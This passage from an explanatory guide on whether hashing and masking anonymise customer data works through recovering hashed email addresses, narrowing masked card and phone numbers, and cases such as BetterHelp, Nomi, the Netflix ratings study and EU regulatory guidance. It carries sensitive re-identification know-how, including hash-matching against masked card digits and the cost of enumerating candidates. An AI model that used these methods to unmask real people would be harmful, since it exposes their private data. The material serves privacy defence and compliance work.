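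These percentages don't apply directly to every customer file. The brokers weren't chosen at random. The researchers used only samples they could get without signing anything, and many other brokers had begun to demand strict contracts after the FTC sued one of their competitors. Someone whose address reaches a data broker has also probably given it to many shops and apps, each of which may have leaked it. A hospital's patient list might contain more people who seldom use their email address. Even so, the password researchers' tools recovered 97% of one sample, although the leaks the team had collected covered only 42% of it.

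### Addresses that are hard to guess

About 3% of the broker hashes, up to 180,000, remained unsolved. Reardon and colleagues couldn't say what those addresses looked like, and none of these studies separately measured how many rare or random addresses can be recovered.

Using an unusual email provider does little to protect a hashed address from being recovered. The recovered addresses included 457 from the US Army, 85 from NASA, 5 from the National Security Agency and 246 from Proton Mail, which advertises itself as a private email service.

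If the part of an email address before the @ sign consists of sixteen random letters and digits, the machine rented in 2018 would need more than 500,000 years to try all the possibilities. Some people create a separate address of this kind for each website. But once a shop leaks its customer file, a guesser can hash the random addresses in it as easily as any others.

A developer can't tell from a column of hashes how many customers have chosen email addresses that are hard to guess. Nora Vale's address, nora.vale@mail.example, follows the name.surname pattern that Acar and colleagues gave as their example of an address to guess.

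## What do the visible digits of a masked card or phone number give away?

The shop's cleaned record still shows the last four digits of Nora's card, 0042. Partial masking hides the other twelve, but the visible digits rule out every card number that doesn't end in 0042. Each visible digit cuts the number of candidates to about a tenth, which removes 3.3 bits of entropy. A mask can leave very few candidates, which is dangerous if a guesser can test them.

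### How many card numbers fit one mask

Most card numbers have sixteen digits. The first six or eight identify the bank or other company that issued the card, and they are not secret. The rest identify the customer's account, except for the last, which is a check digit that anyone can calculate from the others with a public rule called the Luhn formula.

For the short number 2741, for example, the formula doubles every second digit, starting with the last and moving left. The 1 becomes 2, and the 7 becomes 14, whose digits add up to 5. Adding the unchanged 4 and 2 gives 2 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 13. The check digit has to bring this total up to a multiple of ten, so it is 7, and the complete number is 27417.

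Websites use the check digit to catch typing errors. A guesser can use it to discard nine candidates in ten without testing them.

According to *Prefix Count Limits Can Increase First-Hit Discovery in Card Reissuance* (2026), knowing the first p digits of a sixteen-digit card leaves 10¹⁵⁻ᵖ valid numbers, so six known digits leave a billion and eight leave ten million. The paper adds that a shorter list doesn't necessarily help a thief who would accept any working card, because the list may also contain fewer working cards. But every known digit helps someone looking for Nora's card in particular.

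Visible digits at both ends narrow the list of possible numbers much further. *Cracking Credit Card Hashes with PowerShell*, a post by the security company NetSPI, counts a million possible combinations for the six middle digits, of which 100,000 pass the Luhn check. The table below extends these counts to other masks. The times are again minimums and assume the 844 million SHA-256 hashes per second that Marx and colleagues could compute.

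| Visible digits of a sixteen-digit card number | Valid numbers that fit | Time to hash them all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10¹⁵ | 14 days |
| Last four | 100 billion | 2 minutes |
| First six | 1 billion | 1.2 seconds |
| First six and last four | 100,000 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| First eight and last four | 1,000 | 0.001 milliseconds |

The first two rows overstate the guessing needed, because many of the possible prefixes don't belong to any issuer. Nora's mask is in the second row, but it moves to the fourth if a guesser knows her bank and that bank has only one six-digit prefix.

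### A masked number beside a hash

The masked number narrows Nora's card down to 100,000 possibilities but doesn't show which one is right. With only an ordinary hash of the full number, a guesser can check any guess but may have to try a quadrillion. If she has both, she can hash each of the 100,000 candidates until one matches.

An attacker can do this to a whole database too. The security company CyberCX estimates that a 64-core computer could recover about 1,000 card numbers per second, or ten million in three hours, given the hashed and masked versions of each. At 100,000 candidates per card, ten million cards require a trillion hashes, a thousandth as many as it would take to hash every valid sixteen-digit number.

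Adding a different salt to each record hardly helps. The guesser must then search separately for each card, but each search covers only 100,000 candidates. Using a keyed hash does prevent this kind of guessing.

Nora's record has no hash of her card number, so 0042 does little to help someone guess the rest. If the engineer later added one to match chats to payments, the record would contain the last four digits and a hash of all sixteen. Someone with hardware like Marx's could then recover the full number in a few minutes, even without knowing which bank issued the card.

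### What the card industry requires

The *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, version 4.0.1, June 2024) describes recovering a card number from its hashed and truncated versions as "a relatively trivial effort" for a malicious individual. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card companies founded, publishes the standard, and businesses that store or process card numbers have to follow it.

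In the standard, masking hides digits on a screen or a receipt, though the system behind it may still hold the whole number. Truncation permanently deletes some of the digits. The shop's engineer truncated Nora's card number if he removed the twelve digits from the file, but only masked it if the file still contains them.

Staff may see at most the issuer's prefix and the last four digits of a card number, unless they have a business need to see more. The standard also advises companies to show only the digits a job requires, so if a support agent needs only the last four, the screen should hide the prefix as well.

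Companies can protect stored card numbers with truncation, encryption, tokens or hashes. A company that uses hashing must hash the entire number. It may not leave the first six and last four digits visible and hash only the middle, which has only a million possible values. A company that holds both hashed and truncated versions of the same number needs additional controls to stop anyone from combining them.

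Since 31 March 2025, the standard has required companies to use keyed hashes and follow rules on storing, sharing and replacing the key. Before then, it recommended keyed hashes but also accepted ordinary ones "based on strong cryptography". Its stated objective for stored card numbers in general is that nobody can read them from the storage media. The newer rule also aims to prevent anyone from working out a card number from its hash.

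Devices such as ticket gates on public transport hash a passenger's card and pass the result to another system. The key-management rules don't apply to such a device if it has access to only one hash at a time and stores no other account data, but they do apply to the system that collects the hashes.

The new rule also does not cover card numbers hashed before the deadline, according to the council's *Do PCI DSS requirements for keyed cryptographic hashing apply to previously hashed PANs?* (2023). (PAN, or primary account number, is the industry's term for a card number.) A company can therefore comply with the rule and still have years of ordinary hashes in its archives, and a guesser can search those hashes as easily as before.

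In *How can an entity ensure that hashed and truncated versions cannot be correlated?* (2025), the council says the simplest solution is not to store both versions. Companies that need both can use strong, secret salts, which amount to keys, or keep the two versions in separate systems with separate access controls. They can also avoid database links between the versions and monitor for attempts to match them. The council also accepts keyed hashes as a control.

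In *How can hashing be used to protect Primary Account Numbers (PAN)*, the council recommends removing the number instead of hashing it, because a company that hashes a number doesn't need to recover it and someone might crack the hash. This is good advice for a company that hashes out of caution, but it doesn't help the shop's engineer, who wants the hash to match payments.

According to the same answer, a hashed number no longer counts as cardholder data if it is stored in a different environment from the one that hashed it. This determines which payment security rules apply, but not whether the record is anonymous.

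The visible digits of a truncated card number can leave few possibilities for the full number. According to *What are acceptable formats for truncation of primary account numbers?*, companies should normally keep no more than the first six and last four digits, but some card brands allow more if a business needs them. A company must remove at least four digits from a sixteen-digit Discover number, which can leave as few as 1,000 valid numbers. It must remove at least five from a fifteen-digit American Express number, which can leave 10,000.

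Two truncated versions of the same number can also reveal more together than either does alone. Suppose one department keeps the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit card number and another keeps the first ten. Together they hide only two digits, and ten of the hundred possible combinations pass the Luhn check. *Are truncated Primary Account Numbers (PAN) required to be protected* therefore calls for additional controls to prevent anyone from combining the versions when a company uses more than one format.

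These rules may change. In June 2026 the PCI Security Standards Council invited comments on version 4.0.1 as it began work on the next version.

### Masked phone numbers and email addresses

A company can choose which digits its own departments keep, but not which digits other companies show. Phone numbers have no equivalent of the card industry's rules, and websites have masked them in many ways.

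The security researcher Martin Vigo compared the hints that popular websites gave to people who had forgotten their passwords. In *From email to phone number, a new OSINT approach*, he reports that anyone who knew a user's email address could see part of the user's phone number. eBay showed the first three digits and the last two, LastPass the last four, and Google and Facebook only the last two. Someone with accounts at both eBay and LastPass had seven of ten digits exposed, which left a thousand candidates. (Vigo says they started from a billion, but ten digits allow ten billion.)

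Public records of the numbers assigned to phone companies narrowed the list further. For a number from Tacoma, Washington, Vigo had 445 candidates left. He could then find the complete phone number by combining these candidates with the masked email addresses that some services displayed.

Websites often used the same mask for every country, which gave people with short phone numbers even less protection. In Iceland and Estonia, where Vigo found seven-digit numbers, eBay's mask hid only two digits, and LastPass showed both of them. On Saint Helena, where numbers have five digits, a mask that shows the first three digits and the last two reveals the whole number.

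Vigo contacted the services that showed more than two digits. LastPass reduced its hint to the last two digits, and eBay also began showing fewer. PayPal replied that its hint worked as designed. It showed five digits to anyone who knew the email address but only three to someone who also had the password.

Vigo proposed letting users choose a label such as "work phone" to remind them of the right number without showing any of its digits. He told PortSwigger (*Lack of standardization in handling private info*) that companies can't solve the problem individually because each one sees only its own mask.

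Chinese apps have had a similar problem with national ID numbers. These have eighteen digits, and the seventh to fourteenth are the person's date of birth. He, Jia and colleagues (2024, *Maginot Line*) studied 234 apps and found that some showed the first six digits, others showed the last four, and many showed the user's birthday. Together, those three pieces make up the whole number. The researchers say each app probably did nothing wrong by itself.

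The researchers also found an app that masked the ID number on its own screens but shared it with a partner app, which displayed it in full. Many Chinese apps ask for such details as proof of identity. The researchers could get around this check in 49 of the 65 apps that used it, assuming an attacker who could read the user's text messages. Inconsistent masking was only one of several reasons the checks failed. The team experimented on its own accounts and reported the findings to the companies.

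Masked email addresses can give away more than they seem to. Vigo found that Amazon showed the first and last letters of the name, the whole domain, and one symbol for each hidden character. Nora's address would look like this:

n•••••••e@mail.example

If each of the seven hidden characters is a letter, a digit or a full stop, about 95 billion (37⁷) addresses fit the mask, fewer than the 118 billion mobile numbers that Hagen and colleagues searched. Few of the possible addresses look like anyone's name, and a person who knows that the customer is called Nora Vale can fill in the hidden characters without a computer. The domain can also show where someone works or studies.

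### A mask that depended on limited guesses

Google's mask, among the stricter ones, showed only the last two digits of a phone number, as Android Authority's *Google just fixed a bug that made it scary easy for attackers* (2025) describes. For a ten-digit US number, that leaves 100 million candidates, enough to protect the number from someone who can try only a few.

In April 2025 a researcher known as brutecat reported a flaw that allowed far more guesses than that. 404 Media confirmed in its own tests that he could find the phone number linked to a Google account (*A Researcher Figured Out How to Reveal Any Phone Number*). Boing Boing (2025) reported that he could make about 40,000 checks per second on a server that cost 30 cents an hour. A US number took 20 minutes, a British one four minutes and a Singaporean one five seconds.

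Twenty minutes at that speed is 48 million checks, or about half of the 100 million candidates, which is the average number a search has to try. The researcher had no hash of the number, but Google's account recovery form served the same purpose because it confirmed correct guesses. Google paid him $5,000 and had removed the form by 6 June 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025).

### Predicting the hidden digits

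Masking also fails if someone can predict the hidden digits. Acquisti and Gross (2009) showed that this was possible for many US Social Security numbers. At the time, the government assigned the numbers in a regular pattern based on place and date. It also published the numbers of people who had died, to stop impostors from using them. The researchers looked for patterns in this list that they could apply to the living, according to Discover's *Researchers Guess Social Security Numbers From Public Data*.

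The success rate for guessing Social Security numbers depended on how many digits had to be right. Credit agencies were known to accept an inquiry with only seven of the nine digits correct, to allow for errors in their files. Under that rule, ten or fewer attempts would have been enough for 9.2% of all numbers issued after 1988, according to a passage of the paper quoted in *Can Social Security Numbers Be Hacked?* (Mike the Mad Biologist, 2009). In the 25 states with fewer births, the figure was 29.1%. Getting all nine digits right would have taken roughly a hundred times as many attempts.

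Several states had tried to protect Social Security numbers with laws that restricted public use of only the first five digits. Acquisti and Gross thought such laws might be misguided, because those five digits were so predictable. The last four were harder to predict, and the laws left them visible.

A spokesman for the Social Security Administration told reporters that there was no "foolproof" way to predict the numbers and called the suggestion that Acquisti had cracked a code "a dramatic exaggeration". A 9% success rate is not foolproof, but it is enough for a thief with a long list of people to try. The spokesman added that, for unrelated reasons, the agency was already developing a system to assign numbers at random. Numbers issued before that change would still follow the old pattern.

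### When masking is enough

Suppose someone finds Nora's receipt in a bin. The digits 0042 on it leave 100 billion possible card numbers, or 100,000 if the finder also knows the issuer's prefix. The receipt has no hash to test the possible numbers against. The finder could try to pay with one number after another, but the bank or the shop would probably notice long before the right one came up.

Masking works equally well on a support screen. An agent who asks Nora whether she paid with the card ending in 0042 can tell it apart from her other cards without learning the rest of the number. In both cases, the mask only has to stop a person who gets just a few guesses.

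Masking protects a number only under certain conditions. Enough possible numbers must remain after a guesser applies the numbering rules and everything else she knows about the customer, so a short phone number should show fewer digits than a long one. She must not have a hash of the number or access to a website that lets her test thousands of guesses. Every other version of the number that she can see should hide the same digits. If the file leaves the company, the hidden digits should be deleted from it, because someone can unmask a number that is still stored in full.

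A developer preparing training data can check some of this, such as whether the file also contains a hash of the card number, but can't easily check which digits other companies have shown to the same people. Masking the card column also doesn't remove card numbers that customers have typed into the chat.

Even a mask that meets all these conditions protects only the number. About one card in 10,000 ends in 0042, so in a shop with 5,000 customers, Nora's is probably the only one that does. Those four digits would then distinguish her purchases from everyone else's. Under US guidance on health data, even the last four digits of a Social Security number should be removed.

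## Can a hash identify someone if nobody reverses it?

A hash can identify someone in several ways even if nobody reverses it. A company that already has a person's email address can hash it and look for the result in another company's file. Anyone who holds two files containing the same hash can link the matching records, even without knowing whose hash it is. The purchases, places and dates stored beside a hash may also fit only one person. A hard-to-guess email address doesn't prevent any of this.

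### Matching two lists

Suppose the shop wants to show adverts to its past customers on a social network. It hashes their email addresses and uploads the list. The network hashes its own users' addresses with the same function and looks for hashes that appear on both lists. From each match, the network learns which of its users is a customer of the shop.

The network doesn't have to guess, because it has the addresses already, and hashing them all takes only seconds.

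How sensitive a match is depends on the list. Nora may not mind if a social network learns where she bought a fridge, but a match with a counselling service's list reveals that someone is a customer there, which they would want kept private.

### BetterHelp

BetterHelp is an online counselling service that started in 2013 and has signed up more than two million paying users. New visitors filled in a questionnaire on topics such as depression, suicidal thoughts and medication, then gave an email address to open an account. For years, BetterHelp told them in the questionnaire that their answers would "stay private between you and your counselor". On its sites for Christians, LGBTQ people and teenagers, it also promised never to share visitors' email addresses with anyone.

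The FTC's complaint of July 2023, which Clym's *FTC Settles Charges For Use Of Sensitive Data For Advertising* reproduces, alleges that BetterHelp broke these promises. In 2017 and 2018 it uploaded lists of more than seven million email addresses to Facebook, which matched over four million of them to Facebook accounts. In October 2017, BetterHelp uploaded the addresses of all its current and former users, nearly two million people, to show them ads asking them to refer their Facebook friends. It used other lists to advertise to people who had visited its sites and to have Facebook find new people who resembled its users.

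BetterHelp hashed email addresses before uploading them to Facebook. According to the FTC, it did so to hide them from an intruder in a security breach, not from Facebook. Under Facebook's standard terms, which BetterHelp had accepted, Facebook would use the hashes to find the matching accounts. The FTC calls this effectively undoing the hashing, although Facebook only had to compare two lists of hashes. BetterHelp collected email addresses only from people who were interested in therapy, so Facebook learned from each match that one of its users was interested in therapy.

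Facebook also received some of the questionnaire answers. Software on BetterHelp's websites sent it records of what visitors did, along with their email addresses, IP addresses or other identifiers. BetterHelp disguised the more sensitive answers with neutral labels, such as "AddToWishlist" for a visitor who had been in therapy before. In July 2018 a junior marketing analyst told a Facebook employee what that label meant. From November 2018 to March 2020, BetterHelp disclosed to Facebook that more than 1.5 million people had previously been in therapy. Like the hashes, the label failed because the recipient knew what it stood for.

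In addition to sharing data with Facebook, BetterHelp gave Snapchat the email and IP addresses of about 5.6 million visitors in January 2019. It also sent email addresses to Pinterest and to Criteo, an advertising company.

The FTC announced a settlement with BetterHelp in March 2023 and made it final that July, though the agency's 2024 post on hashing dates the case to 2022. BetterHelp neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The *Decision and Order* required it to pay $7.8 million, about four days of its 2021 revenue, and barred it from sharing health information for advertising. BetterHelp also had to identify every outside company that had received personal data without consent, "including hashed or encrypted" data, and tell those companies to delete it.

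About 800,000 people were eligible for refunds, according to ABC News' *BetterHelp customers begin receiving refund notices from $7.8M data privacy settlement* (2024). The FTC reports that a first round of payments in June 2024 totaled nearly $5.2 million. A second round paid another $2.6 million to more than 534,000 people, or about five dollars each.

The eight counts in the FTC's *BetterHelp, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2023) concern careless handling of data, missing consent, hidden or misrepresented sharing, and a seal that falsely implied an outside check on compliance with health privacy law. None concerns hashing itself, but in bringing the case the FTC assumed that sending Facebook a hashed email address disclosed as much as sending the address itself. That assumption is correct about what Facebook could learn about the four million matched people,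 though no court ruled on it because BetterHelp settled.

### Why a secret salt would prevent the match

In the comments on Acar and colleagues' post about hashed email addresses, Acar told a reader who thought salting solved the problem that it doesn't work for matching between companies. If a company uploaded salted hashes to Facebook, they wouldn't match, because Facebook hashes its users' addresses without that salt.

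Another reader pointed out that the company could upload the salt too, though Facebook might not want to rehash all its users' addresses for one advertiser. If the whole list used one salt, rehashing would take only seconds, but Facebook could then match the list as easily as before and also test guesses about the addresses it didn't recognise. A different salt for each address would slow the guessing and the matching equally.

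If the companies exchange only hashes, Facebook must be able to compute the same hash as BetterHelp for any address in order to find its own users on BetterHelp's list. Anyone who can do that can also check whether a guessed address is on the list. A secret key shared by the two companies would prevent a thief who stole only the list from checking guesses, but Facebook would hold the key and learn as much as it did from ordinary hashes.

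### Does a contract make it safer?

Companies that share hashed lists can reply that sharing hashes still exposes less than sending plain addresses, especially if a contract limits what the recipient may do with the hashes. Some go further, such as the advertising company Neustar, whose privacy policy, quoted by Princeton CITP in 2017, described a hashed email address from a client as "de-identified information".

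The more modest claim is partly right. About three million of the addresses that BetterHelp uploaded did not match a Facebook account. If BetterHelp had sent them in plain text, anyone at Facebook with access to the list could have read them. With hashes, someone would have had to guess the addresses first, and a contract can forbid guessing. Hashing also delays a thief who intercepts the list, but the delay may be short, since password researchers recovered 97% of the data brokers' hashes within days.

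Facebook learned that the four million people it matched had used BetterHelp, just as it would have from unhashed email addresses.

A contract could have limited how Facebook used the data, but BetterHelp had only accepted the recipients' standard terms. Facebook's terms allowed it to use information about visitors' actions for research and to improve its products, and Pinterest's were similar. The FTC alleged that Facebook used BetterHelp's data for its own purposes, including improving its advertising products. BetterHelp later deleted some of the data from the advertising platforms, but copies remained in the recipients' underlying databases.

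A stricter contract can help. The FTC's order, for instance, treats a service provider that uses the data only on BetterHelp's instructions differently from an advertising platform that uses it for its own purposes. But such a contract would also protect unhashed addresses. If a company relies on one, its customers are protected by the contract and the recipient's willingness to follow it, and the hash adds little.

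### Nomi and the returning phone

Someone can also track a person by a hash without having the identifier behind it. Nomi Technologies sold shops a service that measured how customers moved. Its sensors picked up the MAC addresses of passing phones, and Nomi hashed each address before storing it. The FTC's *Complaint* against the company calls the hash "a persistent unique identifier" for the phone.

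That was enough to run the service. Nomi stored each hash with the place, date and time, the phone's manufacturer and its signal strength. It could then tell its roughly 45 clients what share of people walked past without coming in, how long visitors stayed, how many came back, and how many had also been to another branch. It collected information on about nine million devices between January and September 2013.

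The shops received only totals, which reveal little about any one customer. But Nomi had to keep a separate history for each phone to calculate those totals. If it had given each visit a new random code, it could still have counted visits and measured their length, but it could not have recognised anyone who returned.

The FTC's 2024 post presents Nomi as a company that wrongly relied on hashing to make data less sensitive. The FTC's 2015 charges were narrower. Nomi's privacy policy had promised that people could opt out of tracking in any shop that used its service. No shop offered an opt-out, and most, if not all, didn't tell customers about the tracking. People could opt out on Nomi's website, but only by giving Nomi the MAC addresses of all their devices, without knowing whether they would ever visit one of these shops.

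The commissioners voted 3-2 for the settlement, which the FTC says prohibited Nomi from misrepresenting people's choices about tracking and how it would notify them. One dissenter argued that Nomi had tried to do more than the law required and had made a mistake that brought it no benefit. The other, Joshua Wright, thought the case would discourage companies from offering such choices, Mondaq reports. The commissioners disagreed about the broken promise, but nobody disputed that a hashed address could be used to recognise a phone.

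### Joining records from different companies

Nomi followed a phone through its own clients' shops, but a hashed email address can link records from unrelated companies if they use the same hash function and spell the address the same way.

Englehardt and his co-authors at Princeton measured how widely email senders pass on such hashes. They signed up for mailing lists on thousands of popular websites and received 12,618 emails from 902 senders. About 29% of the emails passed the recipient's address to at least one other company when opened, and the address was hashed in 68% of these leaks. Opening one email from the deals site LivingSocial contacted 24 outside companies, and ten of them received an MD5 hash of the address.

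Most of those companies also placed or read a cookie, a small file that lets a website recognise a browser. A company that receives the hash and the cookie together can connect the email address to what it has recorded about that browser. If the person deletes the cookie, the company can reconnect the old and new histories the next time it receives the hash. It can link the history from a second device in the same way. If a shop's loyalty card is linked to the same email address, the profile can also include purchases at the till.

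The researchers could see what the companies received but not how they used it, so they relied on the companies' own descriptions. LiveIntent, which sells advertising in emails, told clients that a cookie "represents an anonymous user" while an email address "represents a known customer". It presented hashed addresses as a way to reach people on all their devices, but its privacy policy described hashing as a way to de-identify the same information.

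Companies can also recognise people by codes that aren't hashes. In 2023, the FTC brought a case against Premom, a fertility app that had promised to share only "non-identifiable data". The agency alleged that Premom shared advertising and device identifiers that other companies could use to track its users and work out who they were. In January 2024, it announced a complaint against InMarket, which it accused of using a mobile device identifier to track people over time and across apps without their informed consent. Neither case depended on hashing. An advertising ID has no email address or phone number hidden inside it, so there is nothing to reverse, but a company can still use it to recognise someone.

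### What the number of repeats gives away

As with Smith in the ONS's surname column, a secret key doesn't hide how often a value occurs.

Suppose the shop replaces each customer's home town with a keyed hash and gives an analyst a table of 10,000 customers. One hash appears 4,000 times and the next most common appears 700 times. If the shop's country has one very large city, the analyst can guess that the first hash stands for that city and mark all 4,000 customers as living there, without knowing the key or computing any hashes.

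Unlike a surname such as Smith, an email address normally belongs to one person, so the number of times its hash appears in a table of orders shows how active that customer is. If one hash appears beside 300 orders for animal vaccines and no other appears more than 40 times, a sales representative could probably name the customer. In the New York taxi data, the first clue was a driver with an impossible number of trips. A keyed hash would have prevented Pandurangan from recognising the hash of 0, but that driver would have stood out just as much.

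Counting how often each hash appears works best for identifying people whose counts are extreme. If 2,000 customers have each placed two orders, the counts can't tell them apart. Using a different key for each dataset doesn't change the counts within it, and a developer who wants to recognise returning customers needs each customer's hash to repeat.

### Finding a person from eight films

Even if nobody reverses an ordinary customer's hash, the dates and purchases recorded with it can distinguish her from everyone else. The best-known evidence comes from a dataset that contained no names, email addresses or hashes of them.

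In October 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to recommend films and gave contestants 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of its customers. The company said it had removed all identifying information and left only ratings and dates. It also told subscribers they probably couldn't reliably find even their own records, because it had published only a sample and altered some of the data.

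Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that someone who knew a handful of the films a subscriber had rated, and approximately when, could find her record.

A short calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose that any other subscriber's record agrees with hers on at most one in ten of her ratings. If someone knows eight of her ratings, picked at random, the chance that a given wrong record agrees on all eight is at most one in 100 million. The expected number of wrong matches among N records is therefore at most:

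N × (1/10)⁸ = 480,189 ÷ 100,000,000 ≈ 0.005

With only four known ratings, there could be about 48 wrong matches. Each additional rating cuts that number to a tenth, so one more would offset a tenfold increase in the size of the dataset.

The researchers' method also had to allow for mistakes, since people misremember what a friend watched and when. It scored every record in the dataset by how closely its ratings and dates fitted what the searcher knew. Rarely rated films counted for more, so a film that 100 subscribers had rated had two and a half times the weight of one that 100,000 had rated. The method accepted the best-scoring record only if it was well ahead of the second best, and otherwise reported no match.

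To test it, Narayanan and Shmatikov took records from the dataset and gave the method a few ratings from each, with errors added. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings were enough for 68% of the records if the dates were accurate to within three days. For the rest, the searcher needed about three more bits of information, the amount needed to choose among eight equally likely subscribers.

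Publishing only a sample did little to protect Netflix's subscribers. When the researchers removed a subscriber's record and searched for it, the method usually reported correctly that it wasn't there. They also found no sign that Netflix had significantly altered the ratings.

The 99% measures how distinctive the records were, not how many subscribers anyone named. Naming someone also requires outside information about that person. Narayanan and Shmatikov found such information in signed reviews on the Internet Movie Database. They compared these reviews with the dataset and identified the Netflix records of some known users. The records revealed the users' apparent political preferences and films they had not reviewed publicly.

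Orders, website visits and support chats resemble film ratings in that each person has a few entries out of a huge number of possible ones, and hardly anyone else has the same combination. The result doesn't apply to a file that contains only a hash and a country, because it has nothing comparable to search.

The search worked because each subscriber's ratings were still grouped together. Hashing email addresses consistently also keeps each customer's orders together. A stronger hash function or a secret key would not have changed the result, because the search did not use the value of a record's label.

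Identifying one record can also expose what a person does later. Narayanan and Shmatikov imagined a subscriber, Alice, whose film history someone has already connected to her name. If she opens an account elsewhere under an invented name and mentions a few of the same films, someone could use the old record to identify her. If she used the same email address for both accounts and both companies hashed it the same way, anyone with both files could connect the accounts immediately, even if she never mentioned a film.

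## Do regulators count hashed identifiers as anonymous?

Regulators in the EU, the US and the UK agree that hashing an email address or phone number doesn't make it anonymous if someone can guess the original. Other cases are harder to classify, such as a keyed hash whose key no longer exists, or a coded file that only its sender can connect to names.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU privacy law, covers pseudonymised data but not anonymous data. If the online shop's cleaned chats are anonymous, the GDPR doesn't limit how long the shop keeps them or who it shares them with. If they are only pseudonymised, the shop needs a legal ground for using them, must tell customers who receives them, and generally has to respond when Nora Vale asks for a copy of her chats or asks the shop to erase them.

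### Early European guidance

The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that the EDPB later replaced, classed hashing as pseudonymisation in its Opinion 05/2014 on anonymisation techniques, and said that pseudonymisation is not a method of anonymisation. It gave the same reason Felten had given two years earlier, that someone can guess the input. A salt makes this harder, but the regulators thought recovering the input could still be feasible with reasonable means.

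The opinion also gave companies three questions to ask about a supposedly anonymous dataset: whether someone can single out one person's record, link two records about the same person, or infer new information about a person. A column of hashed email addresses does badly on the first two even if nobody recovers an address.

In their 2019 paper, AEPD and EDPS didn't rule out that a hash might count as anonymous in special circumstances, such as after the company has deleted the original, but they expected a company to analyse the risk for its own system. It has to examine the hash function and the software that runs it, how predictable the inputs are, and how it creates, stores and deletes any salts or keys. It also has to consider the data around the hash, because a hash's position in a table or the date the company stored it can be enough to connect it to another file. To call the result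 anonymous, the company must also establish that it has deleted whatever would permit re-identification and that the technique will remain effective over time.

The two authorities were cautious about treating hashes as anonymous even after the secret used to make them has been deleted. Suppose the shop adds the same secret salt to every phone number before hashing it, and later destroys the salt. The authorities argue that the information still exists, because the salt remains implicit in the hashes. They draw this argument from the theory of encryption. They calculate that if about 95 characters of Spanish text are encrypted with a 256-bit key, only one key will decrypt them into sensible Spanish, so anyone who tried every key would recognise the right one.

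But there are about 10⁷⁷ keys to try. The calculation shows only that the information survives in principle, while under the GDPR what matters is whether anyone could recover it in practice. The paper's other warnings matter more to the shop. The salt may have been short or predictable, someone may have copied it before the shop destroyed it, or researchers may later find a flaw in the hash function.

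The AEPD and EDPS look more favourably on single-use salts. They accept that an identifier could count as anonymised, subject to further safeguards, if the shop generates a new random salt for every value and then deletes the salts and the originals. However, Nora's two messages about the fridge would then carry unrelated hashes. The engineer could no longer use the hashes to tell that both messages came from one customer, so keeping the column would be no more useful than deleting it.

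### WhatsApp's lossy hash

In July 2021, the EDPB's Binding decision 1/2021 assessed a hashing system that WhatsApp was using. When users let the app read their address books, WhatsApp also received the phone numbers of people who had never joined. It put those numbers through what it called a lossy hash, which deliberately gives several phone numbers the same result, and then deleted the numbers. With each hash, it stored the phone numbers of the users who had that contact, so that it could update their contact lists quickly if the person joined later.

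WhatsApp shortened its hashes, so someone guessing the original identifier could not be sure the guess was right. It argued that the result was no longer personal data, and the Irish regulator, which led the case, accepted this in its draft decision. Regulators in other countries objected, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) sided with them. The board considered the hashes together with the numbers of the users linked to them, and concluded that the table as a whole was personal data.

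The linked numbers matter because they can help reveal whose number was hashed. Suppose a lossy hash could stand for any of ten phone numbers, and the users linked to it are three sisters and their dentist. Someone who knows the family may need only one guess to work out whose number it is. The EDPB still cites the decision in its 2026 draft guidelines, for the principle that "the whole context of the processing needs to be considered". In September 2021 the Irish regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million for failing to tell people enough about how it used their data.

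### Why a pseudonym needs a secret

The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025* consider someone who already knows the identifier. If Nora's neighbour knows her email address and that the shop used SHA-256, he can hash the address and look for the result in the shop's file. The EDPB therefore wants the calculation to use a secret that the company keeps, such as a key or a lookup table, so that nobody else can work out the pseudonym from the identifier.

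This is stricter than requiring identifiers that are hard to guess. A stranger with a list of common names could not match the hash of an email address made of sixteen random characters, but a neighbour who has received an email from that address could. Under the board's approach, an ordinary hash falls short of effective pseudonymisation, which is a lower bar than anonymity.

The secret also has to be hard to guess. The board warns against using the date the company processed the data, and gives a random string of twenty letters and digits as a contrasting example. Someone who knew only that the secret was a date from the past ten years would have about 3,650 dates to try. With Marx's hardware, hashing every US Social Security number with each of those dates would take about 73 minutes. The random string would be far harder to guess because it has more than 100 bits of entropy.

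A good secret key meets only part of what the GDPR requires. The legal definition of pseudonymising covers the whole record, while in everyday use the word means only replacing the name with a code. The board tells companies to consider what outsiders can find publicly, including social media posts. A keyed hash in Nora's record would not be enough if the message beside it still mentioned the only vet on the island.

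Even if the shop destroys the key, the data becomes anonymous "only if the conditions for anonymity are met", according to the EDPB. Without the key, nobody can test guesses about the hashed identifiers, but the purchases and dates in the record may still identify someone.

Destroying the key can still change the shop's obligations to its customers. If the shop can show that it can no longer identify Nora in the data, it generally doesn't have to give her a copy of her records or erase them, unless she provides information that lets it find her. Her pseudonym would be enough if she can prove it is hers. The EDPB therefore wants companies to explain how customers can get their pseudonyms.

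If a company that keeps the secret used in its hashing pseudonymises data properly, it may also find it easier to justify using the data without consent, and it may not have to alert every customer after a break-in. But if an intruder reverses the pseudonyms, the EDPB counts that as a data breach in itself, which the company may have to report.

### One file, two legal answers

The EDPB adopted these guidelines in January 2025. Eight months later the EU's highest court decided *EDPS v SRB*, a case about whether data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another.

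In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of the collapse of Banco Popular Español. It later invited the bank's shareholders and creditors to comment. According to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data*, the SRB passed pseudonymised comments to Deloitte, the firm valuing the bank, and the SRB's privacy statement did not mention this. Each comment carried a random code that only the SRB could connect to a name. The codes were tokens, not hashes, so Deloitte could not test guesses against them.

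Some of the commenters complained to the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions. The EDPS found that the SRB should have told them about Deloitte. The SRB replied that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands, so it had not passed on any personal data. A lower EU court annulled the EDPS's decision. On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and sent the case back, as Kancelaria Skarbiec's *Hashing, Pseudonymization, and the Evolving Boundaries of Personal Data Protection* recounts.

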